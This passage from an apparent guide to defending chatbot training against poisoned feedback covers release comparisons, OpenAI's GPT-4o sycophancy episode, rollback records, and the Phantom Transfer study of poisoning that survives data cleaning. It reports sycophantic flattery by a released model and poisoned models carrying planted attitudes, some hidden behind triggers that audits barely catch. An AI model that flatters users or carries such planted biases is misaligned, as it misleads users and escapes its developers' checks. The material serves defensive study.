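| More errors than the previous release | Just as many errors | Undetected accounts, honest users' tastes or some other change |
| Fewer errors than the previous release | About the same as the previous release | The suspects may be honest people correcting a mistake |
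| About the same as the previous release | About the same as the previous release | The labels had no visible effect on these questions |

The second row is easy to misread. Suppose 300 colluders and 200 honest raters each give one rating, and a detector finds only 100 of the colluders. Removing those 100 may change little, because the remaining colluders still match the honest raters in number. A small change therefore wouldn't show that the suspects were innocent or that the topic is safe.

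Two training runs also differ by chance, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect the result. Training each version several times shows how large these differences are. In Wu's tests, comparing several reward models trained with different random choices revealed even the 10% corruption that measuring accuracy had missed. A single corrupted model could be reliably told apart from a clean one at 20% corruption or more. But both tests required a clean reference, which a developer won't have if attackers have contributed to every version.

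Training a large chatbot repeatedly may be too expensive. The developer could instead compare reward models or train a smaller chatbot, though a smaller chatbot is a weaker test because some attacks may work only on larger models. In the experiments with attackers at two stages of training, one combination of poisoned data worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

Fixed questions won't reveal a trigger that nobody knows about. The developer is more likely to find it by giving both versions the prompts that came with the suspect labels, because those prompts may contain the trigger. If the two versions respond very differently to some of them, a reviewer can look for the words those prompts have in common.

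Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss gradual damage. If each of six updates raises the error rate on a topic by three percentage points, a test with 200 prompts will probably miss every step, but the total increase of 18 points would be obvious. Also comparing each update with a fixed older version makes that total visible.

### How OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which ordinary users' ratings had probably helped to make sycophantic, passed almost every test that OpenAI gave it.

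According to OpenAI's second report on the episode, the company tested several changes separately, including the new feedback signal and changes to memory and data freshness, and each looked beneficial. The trouble seems to have come from combining them, so a developer should test the finished update as well as its parts.

Before release, OpenAI measured the model's mathematics, coding and chat performance, checked its safety, and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users who still had the old one. The offline results generally looked good, as did the A/B test results.

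None of the tests that could have affected the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

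The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people used the product. If users rate flattery highly in the training data, they will probably do so again in a trial. A coordinated group could skew both the training data and the trial by voting for its preferred answers.

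OpenAI recognised the problem only after the release, during two days of monitoring. It then announced that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company also promised to change how it collected feedback and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

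A volunteer trial would need some protection against coordinated attackers, who could volunteer too. Testing for sycophancy is simpler and doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the reply. The developer can ask the same factual question twice, once with the user expressing the correct belief and once with the user expressing a false one, and count how often the chatbot changes its answer to agree.

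### Rollback and label records

OpenAI could undo the update quickly because it still had the previous version. Restoring the chatbot alone may not be enough if the developer keeps a reward model trained on poisoned labels, because the next round of preference tuning can bring the same behaviour back. A complete restore point includes the chatbot's weights, the reward models, the filters, any lookup tables, and the instructions placed before each conversation.

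The previous version may not be clean either. If a developer discovers a group in June and finds that its labels went into the March, April and May updates, going back to the April version would leave part of the damage in place. The last clean version is February's, and the developer has to retrain from there without the group's labels.

This is possible only if the developer recorded which labels entered which update. For each label, a useful record contains:

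- a pseudonym for the account that supplied it, and the time
- the prompt, the reply and the version of the chatbot that wrote it
- the filters' decisions and the weight the label received
- every training run that used it, including runs for reward models and safety filters

The record also has to cover data that poisoned models produced. If a poisoned reward model rated a million stored replies as good or bad, those ratings are suspect even though no attacker supplied them. New answers that a poisoned chatbot wrote for later training are also suspect.

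To protect users' privacy, only a small security team should be able to link the pseudonym to an account. The company can delete the link after a fixed period, but deleting it too early would make a slow attack impossible to trace.

Asking users whether they meant a suspicious rating is unlikely to show whether it was genuine, because a malicious user could lie and an honest one could confirm a label they never gave. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they didn't object. Many then gave reasons for preferring it.

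### Poison that survives data cleaning

Records matter all the more because developers can't always find poisoned data by inspecting it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that training text can change a model's attitude towards a subject without visibly mentioning it. In the laboratory, they trained several models on short, apparently harmless answers to ordinary requests. Afterwards, the models often named the attackers' chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, when asked for their favourite.

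None of the 11 data-cleaning methods that Draganov and colleagues tried stopped the attack consistently. They told one language model exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, then had it remove suspicious examples, but it caught fewer than 6%. After training on what was left, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when they removed a tenth of the examples at random. When another model reworded every answer, the share fell only to 44%.

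Examining the finished model worked better. When the researchers asked the poisoned models direct questions, a judging model detected a problem in every test, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of them. These checks were much less effective when the attitude appeared only after a hidden trigger. An automated auditing tool could barely distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

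The attack would be difficult for ordinary chatbot users to copy. It used written examples for the model to imitate, not ratings, and in the main experiments all of the examples were poisoned. Its success also depended on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 in a set of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The danger is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on a large dataset from a single outside supplier.

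Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from, tests of whole datasets, and audits of the trained model. If a supplier or group of accounts turns out to be malicious, the developer should remove everything it contributed, including examples that look harmless, and retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on any of it.
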